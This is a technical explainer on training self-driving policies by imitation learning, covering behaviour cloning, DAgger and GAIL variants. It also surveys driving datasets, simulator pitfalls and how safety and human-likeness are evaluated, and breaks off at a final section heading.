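# Generative imitation learning for self-driving cars: training policies and assessing their safety and human-likeness

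## What it means to learn driving from human examples

Imitation learning methods train a neural network to drive by adjusting it until its output resembles what people did in recorded driving. Engineers could instead write the rules of driving by hand, or define a numerical score for good driving and let an algorithm search for behaviour that scores highly. Both alternatives are difficult because people can drive well without being able to say exactly how small a gap is too small, or how far to creep forward before the other driver gives way.

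*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) traces learning to drive from human examples back to ALVINN, a late-1980s neural network that mapped camera images to steering commands, and then to Nvidia's PilotNet, which did the same with deeper networks and far more data. Generative imitation learning is a later branch, in which a network learns to produce whole stretches of plausible driving, usually by practising in a simulator. Its developers tend to claim both that the resulting system drives safely and that it drives like a person, and these claims need separate evidence.

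### Where the policy sits

Most automated cars split driving into four steps. Perception software turns camera and lidar signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. A planner then chooses what the car should do, and a controller carries out that choice through steering, throttle and brake. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator that follows these steps and is based on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. Planners in nuPlan output a series of future positions and headings, and the controller works out a motion that a real car could follow.

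The policy is the function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. In "end-to-end" systems, one network maps camera images to a planned path, so the policy also includes perception. The car that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle.

A car entering a roundabout illustrates the remaining terms. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator made from recordings of more than 750 vehicles at one American roundabout. Suppose the ego vehicle is nearing the entry while another car comes around from the left. The *state* is the information the policy receives at that instant. In this simulator, it consists of the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn, plus the relative position and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of five sectors around it. The *action* is an acceleration, since the simulator keeps the car on its recorded path and the policy controls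 only the timing. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from approach to exit, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by a human driver. A *reward* is a number that rates each state and action, such as a small positive value for progress or a large penalty for a crash. The recordings contain no rewards, and imitation learning exists largely because good ones are so hard to write.

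### Copying actions, and how the errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, treats each recorded instant as a separate exercise: given this state, predict the driver's action. Training minimises the average mismatch over N recorded pairs,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where π is the policy and ℓ is a penalty such as the squared difference between predicted and actual acceleration. Once the recordings exist, cloning needs neither a simulator nor any further help from a driver.

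The weakness is that the policy learns from states reached by a human driver but must act on the road in states reached by its own driving. This mismatch is called covariate shift. If the cloned policy brakes slightly late at the roundabout, the car reaches the line faster than any recorded driver did. The network has no examples of that situation, so its next action is likely to be worse. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured covariate shift in a driving model called garage. From positions that the human driver had reached, garage's plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames inside a junction. When garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

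How bad can it get? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard answer. Let a drive last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the cloned policy err with probability ε in the states a human visits. Then its total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the drive's length. If a policy has probability ε of making its first error at any given step, the chance that this error falls on step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that cannot recover then errs at every remaining step. A longer drive gives the policy more chances to make that first error and leaves more steps after it.

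A different family of methods compares whole patterns of driving. The object of comparison is the *state-action occupancy*: how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where γ, a number just below 1, sets how fast the weight falls off. A policy that keeps arriving too fast at the line spends time in states the humans rarely visited, and the mismatch shows up in ρ even if each single action looked reasonable. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards a policy for behaviour that a classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's, works on this quantity. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved that the worst-case shortfall grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) for cloning, and only in proportion to it for GAIL.

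With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the quadratic bound T²ε is 100 and the linear bound Tε is 1. However, ε measures a different error in each bound. For cloning, it is the error in states the human visited, which anyone can estimate from recordings held back from training. The linear bound requires a small error in the states the policy itself brings about, which is hard to achieve. Xu and Yu's version also measures error as a distance between occupancies, and they caution that their result does not mean GAIL is better overall.

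The bound of 100 rules out nothing here, because a drive of 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step cannot have a total cost above 100. By the formula above, even a policy that never recovers from its first error would spend about 37 of the 100 steps lost, compared with about half a step in a 10-step drive. The important result is that a drive ten times as long has roughly seventy times as many lost steps.

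The bound also does not predict what a particular cloned policy will do. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the learner's shortfall can grow only linearly with the horizon, without a simulator, if training penalises the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the same rule applies at every time step, and that the network can represent the expert. In a simulated walking task, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. Human driving does not fit the first condition well, because two drivers in the same state do different things, sometimes because one saw an indicator light that the recorded state leaves out. The paper found that quadratic growth can return when experts vary in this way.

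The bound also treats all mistakes alike, although some matter more than others on the road. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, four models completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of equally long turns. On straight stretches, the models steer a drifting car back on course. At junctions, rotating the car by four degrees at the entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by five centimetres made almost no difference.

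### Asking an expert for corrections

If the trouble is a lack of examples from the policy's own mistakes, the obvious cure is to collect some. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the human demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
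4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

Their guarantee limits the extra cost to at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This bound is linear in T only if u does not grow with T. If the car has drifted ten centimetres within its lane, u is small. But if it has pulled out in front of a lorry, even an expert may be unable to prevent a crash. In that case u can be as large as the cost of the whole remaining drive, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

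Expert labelling is also laborious in driving. After every round of training, someone has to specify, moment by moment, the steering and braking they would apply in a car they are not controlling. Collecting the states on a real road would mean letting a partly trained policy make its mistakes there. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labelling as the limit on how far DAgger scales, and Jamgochian and colleagues give the same reason for using GAIL, which needs a simulator but no expert available during training.

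A rule can replace the expert. Gao and colleagues let a small lane-keeping model drive in simulation and automatically labelled each state it reached with a path back to the line the human driver had followed. The model passed 51% of turns after training on recordings alone and 76% after this further stage. The method suits steering because the human's line through a junction remains a sensible target for a car that has strayed. Timing is harder to correct, because if the ego vehicle reaches a roundabout two seconds late, the recorded driver's speed doesn't show how to respond to a car that now blocks the way. Gao and colleagues did not try to correct speed with these labels.

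### Why "generative"

Suppose that half the recorded drivers at a roundabout, faced with the same approaching car, accelerated at 2 m/s² to go ahead of it, and half braked at 2 m/s² to let it pass. A network trained to minimise squared error will output the average acceleration, which is zero. The self-driving car then enters the roundabout at constant speed, which none of the drivers did and which may well cause a collision.

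A generative policy learns the distribution of plausible behaviour and draws a sample from it, so it sometimes goes and sometimes waits. Sampling is still needed when the policy receives route instructions, because, as *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) points out, a command such as "turn left" sets the direction but leaves several valid actions that the data does not label. The shape of the distribution also matters, because a cloned policy that outputs a single bell curve over accelerations, like the one in Jamgochian and colleagues' comparison, still puts its peak at zero in this example. Faithful sampling also reproduces unwanted behaviour, so if one driver in a hundred forced their way in, a perfect imitator will do so about as often.

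### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's predicted actions or path with a recording, without letting the policy drive. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive a simulated car, so each action affects what happens next. The other road users in the simulation may repeat their recorded movements whatever that car does (log replay) or respond to it (reactive traffic).

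The usual yardstick in these tests is a set of hand-written rules, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised it to reproduce motorway jams. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + v·h + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

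Here v₀ is the desired speed, s₀ the gap kept at standstill, h the time gap to the car ahead, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. With Jamgochian and colleagues' settings, a car travelling at 8 m/s with a 14-metre gap accelerates gently, at 0.3 m/s², if the leader matches its speed. If the leader is travelling at 4 m/s, the following car brakes at about 1.4 m/s². The rule avoids collisions when one car follows another in a lane. It doesn't specify which car to follow at a roundabout, where cars using it crashed in about a third of runs.

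IDM has nonetheless outperformed learned planners. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) evaluated it on nuPlan alongside PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the car's own recent motion and the centreline of its route, so it has no information about other traffic.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, log replay |
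|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |

PDM-Open, a planner that ignores all other vehicles, had the best open-loop score in the study. In one scenario it chose the same lane as the human but left the road as its errors accumulated. The IDM planner chose a different lane, which gave it a very low open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. IDM's closed-loop score hardly changes when the other vehicles replay their logged trajectories, so little of its score seems to come from the fact that nuPlan's reactive traffic also runs on IDM.

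Learned planners have since overtaken plain IDM in closed loop. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to stay close to the recorded driver's position and speed while driving in simulation, and it scored 87 on the same scenarios with reactive traffic. The same network scored 32 when trained by cloning, but a more elaborate planner trained only by cloning recordings reaches 83.

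The gap between the two kinds of test remains, though. NAVSIM, the benchmark developers mostly use to compare end-to-end models, scores short plans made from recorded or pre-rendered views, so a model's steering never changes what it sees next. Gao and colleagues found that four leading models planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully, but passed between 9% and 68% when they drove in closed-loop simulators.

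### Driving safely and driving like a person

Driving safely and driving like a human are different goals. A car that stops at the entry to a roundabout and never moves again won't hit anyone, but no human drives that way. People also crash, so a perfect copy of human driving would include crashes.

The same split between safety and human-likeness appeared in two trained policies that Jamgochian and colleagues tested at a roundabout. Their GAIL policy's accelerations were distributed much like a human driver's, with a divergence of 0.016, where zero means identical, but it collided in about 32% of runs. Their second policy, SHAIL, chooses among simple speed targets and rules out any that would hit another vehicle if that vehicle held its speed. It collided in about 22% of runs, which is still unsafe by any ordinary standard. Its divergence was higher, at 0.312, because the car held one fixed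 acceleration after another and moved in jerks. How human-like a policy appears also depends on the measure. Ten seconds into a run, both policies were about 15 metres from where the human driver had been, so they were about equally human-like by that measure.

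## Choosing the driving records and the simulator

Anyone training a policy like those Jamgochian and colleagues tested at a roundabout first has to choose the driving records and the simulator. Mistakes in these choices are hard to undo, because a policy cannot imitate driving that is missing from the records, and it will keep any behavior that the simulator rewards.

### Five public datasets

NGSIM is the oldest of the five datasets. The US Department of Transportation filmed its motorway traffic in 2005 from the tops of tall buildings. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) used a drone hovering beside German motorways. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) filmed roundabouts, merges and junctions, choosing busy sites and rush hours. The other two, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, the dataset and simulator described earlier, come from cars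 fitted with cameras and lidar. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) built the Waymo dataset by searching a far larger archive for merges, turns across traffic and close encounters.

| Dataset | Place | Hours | Recorded from | Scarce or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorways) | Los Angeles and Emeryville, California | 1.5 | Cameras on tall buildings | Near-collisions; reliable speeds |
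| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne | 16.5 | Drone | Junctions, jams, night, bad weather, near-collisions |
| INTERACTION | 11 sites in the US, China, Germany and Bulgaria | 16.5 | Drones and traffic cameras | Long drives; crashes, apart from a slight one |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 574 | Waymo's cars | Road users hidden or out of range; uneventful driving |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,282 | Company cars | Heavy rain and night |

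The total hours in a dataset can be misleading. highD follows each vehicle for a median of 13.6 seconds, and Waymo's segments last 20 seconds, so neither can show how a person drives over half an hour. On the other hand, Zhan and colleagues filmed 7,496 vehicles at one American roundabout in under three and a half hours. Many of those drivers faced nearly the same choice, which a car recording as it drives around a city rarely captures. A generative policy needs such repeats to learn that some people go and others wait.

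Crashes are almost absent from all five. Rahmani and colleagues note that existing datasets mostly capture ordinary driving and badly under-represent near-misses. The records also rarely show a car recovering from the edge of its lane, because competent drivers correct a drift while it is still small. *SimScale* (2025) creates artificial recoveries by placing the car in positions such as off-centre in its lane or about to collide, generating the matching camera view, and computing a "pseudo-expert" path back to safety. The policy then learns from computed recoveries, which may not resemble a person's.

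### Who the demonstrator is

The demonstrators in the drone recordings are members of the public who don't know they are being filmed, so they drive naturally. Some force their way into a roundabout against the right of way. nuPlan's demonstrators are company employees. Karnchanachari and colleagues told them to drive naturally and safely along known routes, such as those between hotels and casinos in Las Vegas. A policy that copies them will resemble a careful professional, which may not be what its developer means by "human-like".

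Karnchanachari and colleagues also point out that most other datasets recorded from cars, including Waymo's, mix manual and automated driving. A policy trained to imitate the recording car in such data may therefore be imitating another company's software.

The surrounding cars can also serve as demonstrators, but the recording car sees only part of what their drivers responded to. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the sensors by a parked van, the data shows a car braking for no apparent reason. Zhan and colleagues give this as a main reason to film traffic from above.

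### From positions to actions

A drone records where a car was and has no access to its pedals. To get an action, researchers take three successive positions x, a time dt apart, and compute

acceleration ≈ [x(t + dt) − 2x(t) + x(t − dt)] / dt².

Calculating acceleration from recorded positions involves dividing by dt², the square of the time between frames, which magnifies small position errors. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, show that if position errors are independent with variance σ², the acceleration error has variance 6σ²/dt⁴. At ten frames a second, a position error of 10 centimetres, about one pixel in highD's video, produces an acceleration error of about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of free fall. In NGSIM's first release, two thirds of the accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s²,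 and drivers appeared to switch between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) describes the same problem in current video-based tracking.

Smoothing is therefore unavoidable, but it also removes real events. Thiemann and colleagues average neighbouring values with weights that fall off exponentially, over 0.5 seconds for position, 1 second for speed and 4 seconds for acceleration. They warn that smoothing positions too much makes lane changes appear to take longer. Emergency braking is distorted more. Their formula reduces one second of braking at 6 m/s² to 0.7 m/s², so a policy trained on that record would learn that people barely brake in an emergency.

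Other pipelines fit each track to a model of how vehicles move. The highD pipeline assumes roughly constant acceleration. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, fitted NGSIM tracks to a "bicycle model", which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel, so that the smoothed tracks show motion a car could make. None of these methods can correct a track that has drifted away from its vehicle. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+* (2022) compared NGSIM's tracks with the original video and found this kind of drift.

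Filtering can remove whole situations. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, recorded one driver in a Toyota Prius. They deleted lane changes and stretches with no car ahead. They also deleted the moments when another car cut in, because the radar's jump from the old lead car to the new one produced impossible decelerations. Only steady car-following remained, so the policy had no example of how a person responds when another car cuts in. Training with squared error also averaged away the driver's quick corrections.

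### How much more data helps

nuPlan's 1,282 hours are few by industry standards. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, with all automated miles left out. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the movements of eight road users at once. For a computing budget C, the best network size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computing therefore calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

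As the budget grew, prediction error fell along a smooth curve, and so did the number of failures when the researchers adapted the networks to follow a route and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. This is encouraging because open-loop and closed-loop scores disagreed badly in Dauner and colleagues' comparison. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that such comparisons mix planners of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale. But they counted a run as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the failure curve mixes safety with human-likeness and does not by itself show that larger models crash less.

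The gains also level off, with error approaching a floor, since the curves fit better with a constant added. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this floor comes from the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the simple description of each scene. Most of the data also shows cars driving straight ahead, so another thousand hours of similar driving would probably add little. A developer with few examples of unusual situations should collect those first.

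Recording other drivers is a cheaper way to collect data. Ten miles of other road users' driving, recorded by Waymo's cars, reduced the error in predicting how Waymo's own car drives about as much as two or three miles driven by its safety drivers. A policy that also learns from a reward needs less data, and 30 minutes of human driving can be enough.

### What each simulator can wrongly teach

Quite apart from whether its scores predict results on the road, a simulator shapes the habits a policy forms in training.

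**Log replay** needs no model of other drivers. Canevaro and colleagues chose it because they reward the policy for staying close to the recorded driver's path, which stops being a sensible target once the other cars react to something new. Zhan and colleagues consider replay suitable when the other cars' movements don't depend on the ego vehicle, for instance when the ego vehicle has to give way.

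In other cases, replayed cars drive into the ego vehicle. *AETHER* (2026) examined 200 collisions with other vehicles under log replay in which the ego vehicle was not at fault, and 98% were hits from behind. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of them, so sudden braking was rarely the cause. More probably, the ego vehicle had fallen behind the recorded driver's position, and the car behind followed its recorded path without reacting. A policy penalised for every such crash will learn to avoid being hit from behind too strongly, and will hurry where a sensible driver would slow down. Replay can also encourage inconsiderate driving. If a recorded car braked to let the human in, it brakes at the same moment for the policy, however the policy behaves. *Argus* (2026), a system that trains a policy to drive from camera images, addresses the problem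 of rear-end collisions by treating them as a separate event with its own fixed penalty.

The damage may not show when a policy is tested among replayed cars. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024) compared motorway policies trained to control a single car among replayed cars with policies trained to control every car. The first group did worse than the second when controlling all the traffic, but about as well when controlling a single car among replayed cars.

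Jamgochian and colleagues used **log replay with emergency braking** in their tests. The other cars followed their recordings until one was about to cause a collision that would not be the ego vehicle's fault. That car then switched to IDM and braked. This prevents many unrealistic crashes and leaves the recorded traffic otherwise intact. However, a policy trained this way could learn to rely on the vehicle behind always stopping in time, and so brake hard even in front of a lorry.

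**Rule-based reactive traffic** goes further by making every vehicle respond all the time. nuPlan's IDM vehicles, for example, follow the centre of their lane. The IDM formula has no reaction time, so the driver behind starts braking at once when the policy cuts in, and the policy can learn to cut in anywhere. nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings and don't react to the policy, because Karnchanachari and colleagues found their behaviour too hard to model.

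**Learned reactive traffic** replaces the formula with networks trained on recordings. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested several of these networks by making the automated car depart from its recorded path. All of them collided with the car far less often than replayed traffic did. But those trained by imitation collided with it much more often than when it kept to the recording, because they too suffer from covariate shift. A policy can then learn to treat a simulated driver's error as normal human behaviour. The most realistic traffic is also not always the most responsive. The CATK model matched the recordings better than SMART but reacted slightly worse.

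Some of these simulators have a setting for how aggressively the other cars drive. In *Apollo World* (2026), the ego vehicle collided in 2.1% of runs among the most conservative drivers and 15.6% among the most aggressive. A policy may learn to push in if it trains among conservative drivers, or to be timid if it trains among aggressive ones. Mixing kinds of traffic may help. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training among reactive cars did better in the first second of a run, while training among replayed cars did better after four seconds if the car replanned every half-second. An equal mix of the two was the most robust.

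**Learned simulators that generate sensor data** are used for policies that drive from camera images. *Argus* first trains its policy in self-play, where copies of the policy drive the other cars, and then adds camera scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. Because the reconstruction is limited, a penalty discourages the car from straying more than two metres from the centre of a corridor. The policy chooses its own speed and position within the corridor but gets little practice at recovering from further out. Other simulators generate the video outright. *ReactDrive* (2026) produces video in which other cars respond to changes in the ego vehicle's path, and identifies distorted or suddenly appearing road users as a failure of such video. A policy that sees enough of these glitches may learn to ignore anything that appears suddenly, including a real child stepping out from behind a van.

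### Checks before training

1. Feed the recorded actions back through the simulator. The car should complete the drive without crashing, as it did in every run of Jamgochian and colleagues' simulator. If it doesn't, the extracted actions or the simulated car are wrong.
2. Find the hardest braking in the raw tracks, check it against the video where there is any, and see how much of it survives smoothing.
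3. Count the cut-ins, near-collisions and recoveries left after filtering.
4. Make the ego vehicle dawdle, then make it barge in. Note who hits it and who gives way.
5. Find out what happens after a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a simulator that can ignore the collision, remove the cars or stop them where they are. Stopping them is the most realistic, but the policy then also has to learn to drive around the wrecks.
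6. Hold back whole recordings for testing. Random moments won't do, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. Jamgochian and colleagues' GAIL policy collided in 48% of runs on a recording left out of training, against 32% when they trained and tested on the same one. Both recordings came from the same roundabout.

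## Training a policy with generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks together, a policy that drives in a simulator and a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given pair of state and action comes from a human recording rather than from the policy. The policy's reward increases with that estimate.

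### The objective

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed the method as a more direct alternative to inverse reinforcement learning. That older approach searches for a reward under which the human's behaviour would be the best possible, then trains a policy to maximise it. Many versions are very slow because they retrain the policy every time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that this procedure ends in a policy whose state-action occupancy is close to the human's, so an algorithm can try to match the human's occupancy directly.

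An exact match would be a bad target. Even a large set of recordings contains a tiny share of all possible state-action pairs, and a policy that had to match it exactly could never enter a situation that the recordings happened to miss. Ho and Ermon therefore treat two occupancies as close if a classifier cannot easily tell them apart. Writing D(s, a) for the discriminator's output, the objective is

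min over π, max over D of E_human[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where each E is an average over state-action pairs from that source. Training the discriminator raises this quantity by pushing D towards 1 on human pairs and towards 0 on the policy's pairs. Training the policy lowers it again, by finding behaviour that gets a high D.

For a fixed policy, a little calculus gives the best possible discriminator:

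D(s, a) = ρ_human(s, a) / (ρ_human(s, a) + ρ_policy(s, a)).

An output of 0.9 therefore means that the pair occurs nine times as often in human driving as in the policy's. If the two occupancies match everywhere, D is 0.5 everywhere and the policy needs no further correction.

### One round of training

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, brought GAIL to driving. One round of training goes like this:

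1. Start the simulator from a recorded moment and let the policy drive. Kuefler and colleagues used runs of 100 steps, or ten seconds, and ended a run early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed.
2. Mix the resulting state-action pairs with an equal number from the recordings. Train the discriminator to output 1 for the human pairs and 0 for the policy's.
3. Put each simulated pair through the updated discriminator and assign it the reward −log(1 − D).
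4. Update the policy so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Suppose the policy reaches the roundabout line much faster than people do, and the discriminator outputs 0.1. The reward is −log(0.9), or 0.11. An output of 0.5 would give a reward of 0.69, and an output of 0.9 would give 2.30. The reward curve is nearly flat at low outputs, so the policy gains almost nothing from slightly improving very bad driving.

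Step 4 needs reinforcement learning because GAIL treats the simulator as a black box. The algorithm cannot calculate how a slightly different steering angle would have changed the reward two seconds later, so it has to try many actions and estimate which ones helped. The estimates are noisy, and one large update based on a bad estimate can ruin a policy that was driving well. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which both Ho and Ermon and Kuefler and colleagues used, limits the damage. It maximises the average of

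[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] · A(s, a),

on condition that the new policy's action probabilities stay within a set distance of the old ones, averaged over the states visited. Here A(s, a), the advantage, is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that state. Proximal policy optimisation, a simpler successor, removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probabilities far from 1.

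GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as the experts. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much simulation as training the experts on the true reward. Later work on driving starts from a cloned policy, which should reduce the simulation needed.

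### Labels and signs

Papers differ on which class they label 1. Kuefler and colleagues label human driving 1, whereas Ho and Ermon label the policy's driving 1, which changes the reward to −log D. The two versions are equivalent, but combining the discriminator from one with the reward from the other will reward the policy for driving unlike a person. A quick test is to print D for some human driving held back from training and see whether the values are mostly above or below 0.5.

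The form of the reward matters too. With human driving labelled 1, three forms are in use:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The first reward is always positive, so the policy gains reward for every extra second on the road and loses any later reward if a crash ends the run. The second, log D, is always negative, so if crashes end the run, a policy that drives badly can limit its total penalty by crashing early. However, log D changes steeply where D is small, which gives the policy a much stronger learning signal early in training.

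### The first results on motorways

Kuefler and colleagues trained their policy on the two NGSIM motorways. The policy received 51 numbers: eight describing the car and its lane, the distance and closing speed along each of 20 beams around the car, and three flags for colliding, leaving the road and reversing. It output a normal distribution over acceleration and turn rate, from which the simulator sampled an action. The other cars replayed their recorded movements but could brake in an emergency.

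Kuefler and colleagues compared four neural policies, two trained by GAIL and two by cloning, with three baselines. One policy in each pair had a memory of earlier observations. The baselines were a fixed normal distribution that did not depend on the surroundings, an older statistical form of cloning, and IDM combined with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. The team simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times for every model.

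The cloned policy without memory stayed closest to the recorded car for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up and GAIL stayed closer. Only GAIL and the hand-written rules kept the car on the road for long stretches, and GAIL's lane-change rate was closest to the human rate. Memory improved the GAIL policy but mostly did not help the cloned one, so memory alone does not fix covariate shift.

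The collision figures are harder to interpret. GAIL with memory crashed about as often as IDM and MOBIL, which should hardly ever crash, and Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed traffic was a cause. They also trained and tested in the same simulator, on the same two roads, so their results don't show how well GAIL drives on a new motorway.

GAIL's driving was also jittery. On straight road, where a person holds the wheel still, the policy with memory alternated between small left and right turns. Its average actions were close to human ones, but its turn rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) were not. This is probably because the discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time. Each small turn looks human on its own, and the objective doesn't compare sequences, so it misses the odd switch from left to right a tenth of a second later.

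### One policy for many cars

A policy trained to drive one car while the others replay recorded human driving does worse when it controls every car. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, attribute this to covariate shift. When the policy also drives the neighbouring cars, they no longer behave as they did in training. Each car's small errors put the others in unfamiliar situations, and a whole stretch of traffic can fail.

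Bhattacharyya and colleagues addressed this with PS-GAIL ("PS" stands for parameter sharing), which uses one network to drive every controlled car during training. The cars behave differently because each receives its own observations, and the network learns from all of their experience. Since the traffic changes whenever the policy does, they made the task harder gradually, adding ten controlled cars every 200 rounds until there were 100. Going by their settings, one training run used 18 million state-action pairs, or 500 hours of simulated driving summed over all the cars.

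In tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recordings over 20 seconds than ordinary GAIL did, with fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. Both methods got worse as the number of controlled cars rose, but PS-GAIL did so more slowly. PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers want the same things and that no driver's reward depends on what the others do, which the researchers admit is untrue of real traffic. Someone training only an ego vehicle doesn't need PS-GAIL unless the same policy will also drive the surrounding traffic.

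PS-GAIL also replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score. In this Wasserstein version of the objective, the network that produces the score, called a critic, is trained to maximise the average score of human pairs minus the average score of the policy's pairs, with a penalty for scores that change too abruptly. The advantage of this score is that it can still distinguish bad driving from worse driving when both are easy to tell from a person's.

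### Drivers with different styles

Recordings include people who drive differently, and GAIL does not separate their driving styles. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) used camera images to train policies on 80 recordings of people overtaking in a racing simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The GAIL policy passed on the right and then, with the other car already behind it, swung suddenly to the left. It had matched most of the state-action pairs from both manoeuvres without reproducing either manoeuvre as a whole.

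InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a code c drawn at random at the start of each run and then held fixed. A second classifier, Q, tries to recover the code from the states and actions, and the policy earns an additional reward proportional to

log Q(c | s, a).

With two codes, a classifier that gives each code equal probability scores log 0.5, or −0.69, while one that always gives the correct code a probability of 1 scores 0. The policy can raise the score above −0.69 only by driving recognisably differently under each code. In the overtaking task, one code came to mean passing on the left and the other passing on the right, although the recordings were unlabelled. When Li and colleagues applied Q to the human demonstrations, it classified 81.9% of the state-action pairs correctly, compared with 50% for chance and 85.8% for a standard classifier trained with labels. The developer still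 has to choose the number of codes and how often each should occur.

When the policy takes over from a particular driver, a randomly chosen code can give it a different driving style. If the driver has been tailgating, for example, the car might drop back for no reason. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, infer the code from the driving just before the handover, which they call the burn-in. They trained their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, on simulated cars driven around an oval track by IDM with four settings: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating.

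Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16 for agreement with the true driving styles, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained with labels scored 0.95, so the data contained most of the information needed to identify style, and Burn-InfoGAIL missed much of it. Over 30 seconds, plain GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average driving, while Burn-InfoGAIL held its speed.

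None of these policies drove well. Runs continued after a crash, and Burn-InfoGAIL spent 7% of its time off the road and 6% in collision. GAIL spent 17% off the road, 6% in collision and 18% in reverse. Because the demonstrations came from rule-based drivers, the experiment does not show whether the method can find the less regular styles of real drivers.

### Recovering a reward as well as a policy

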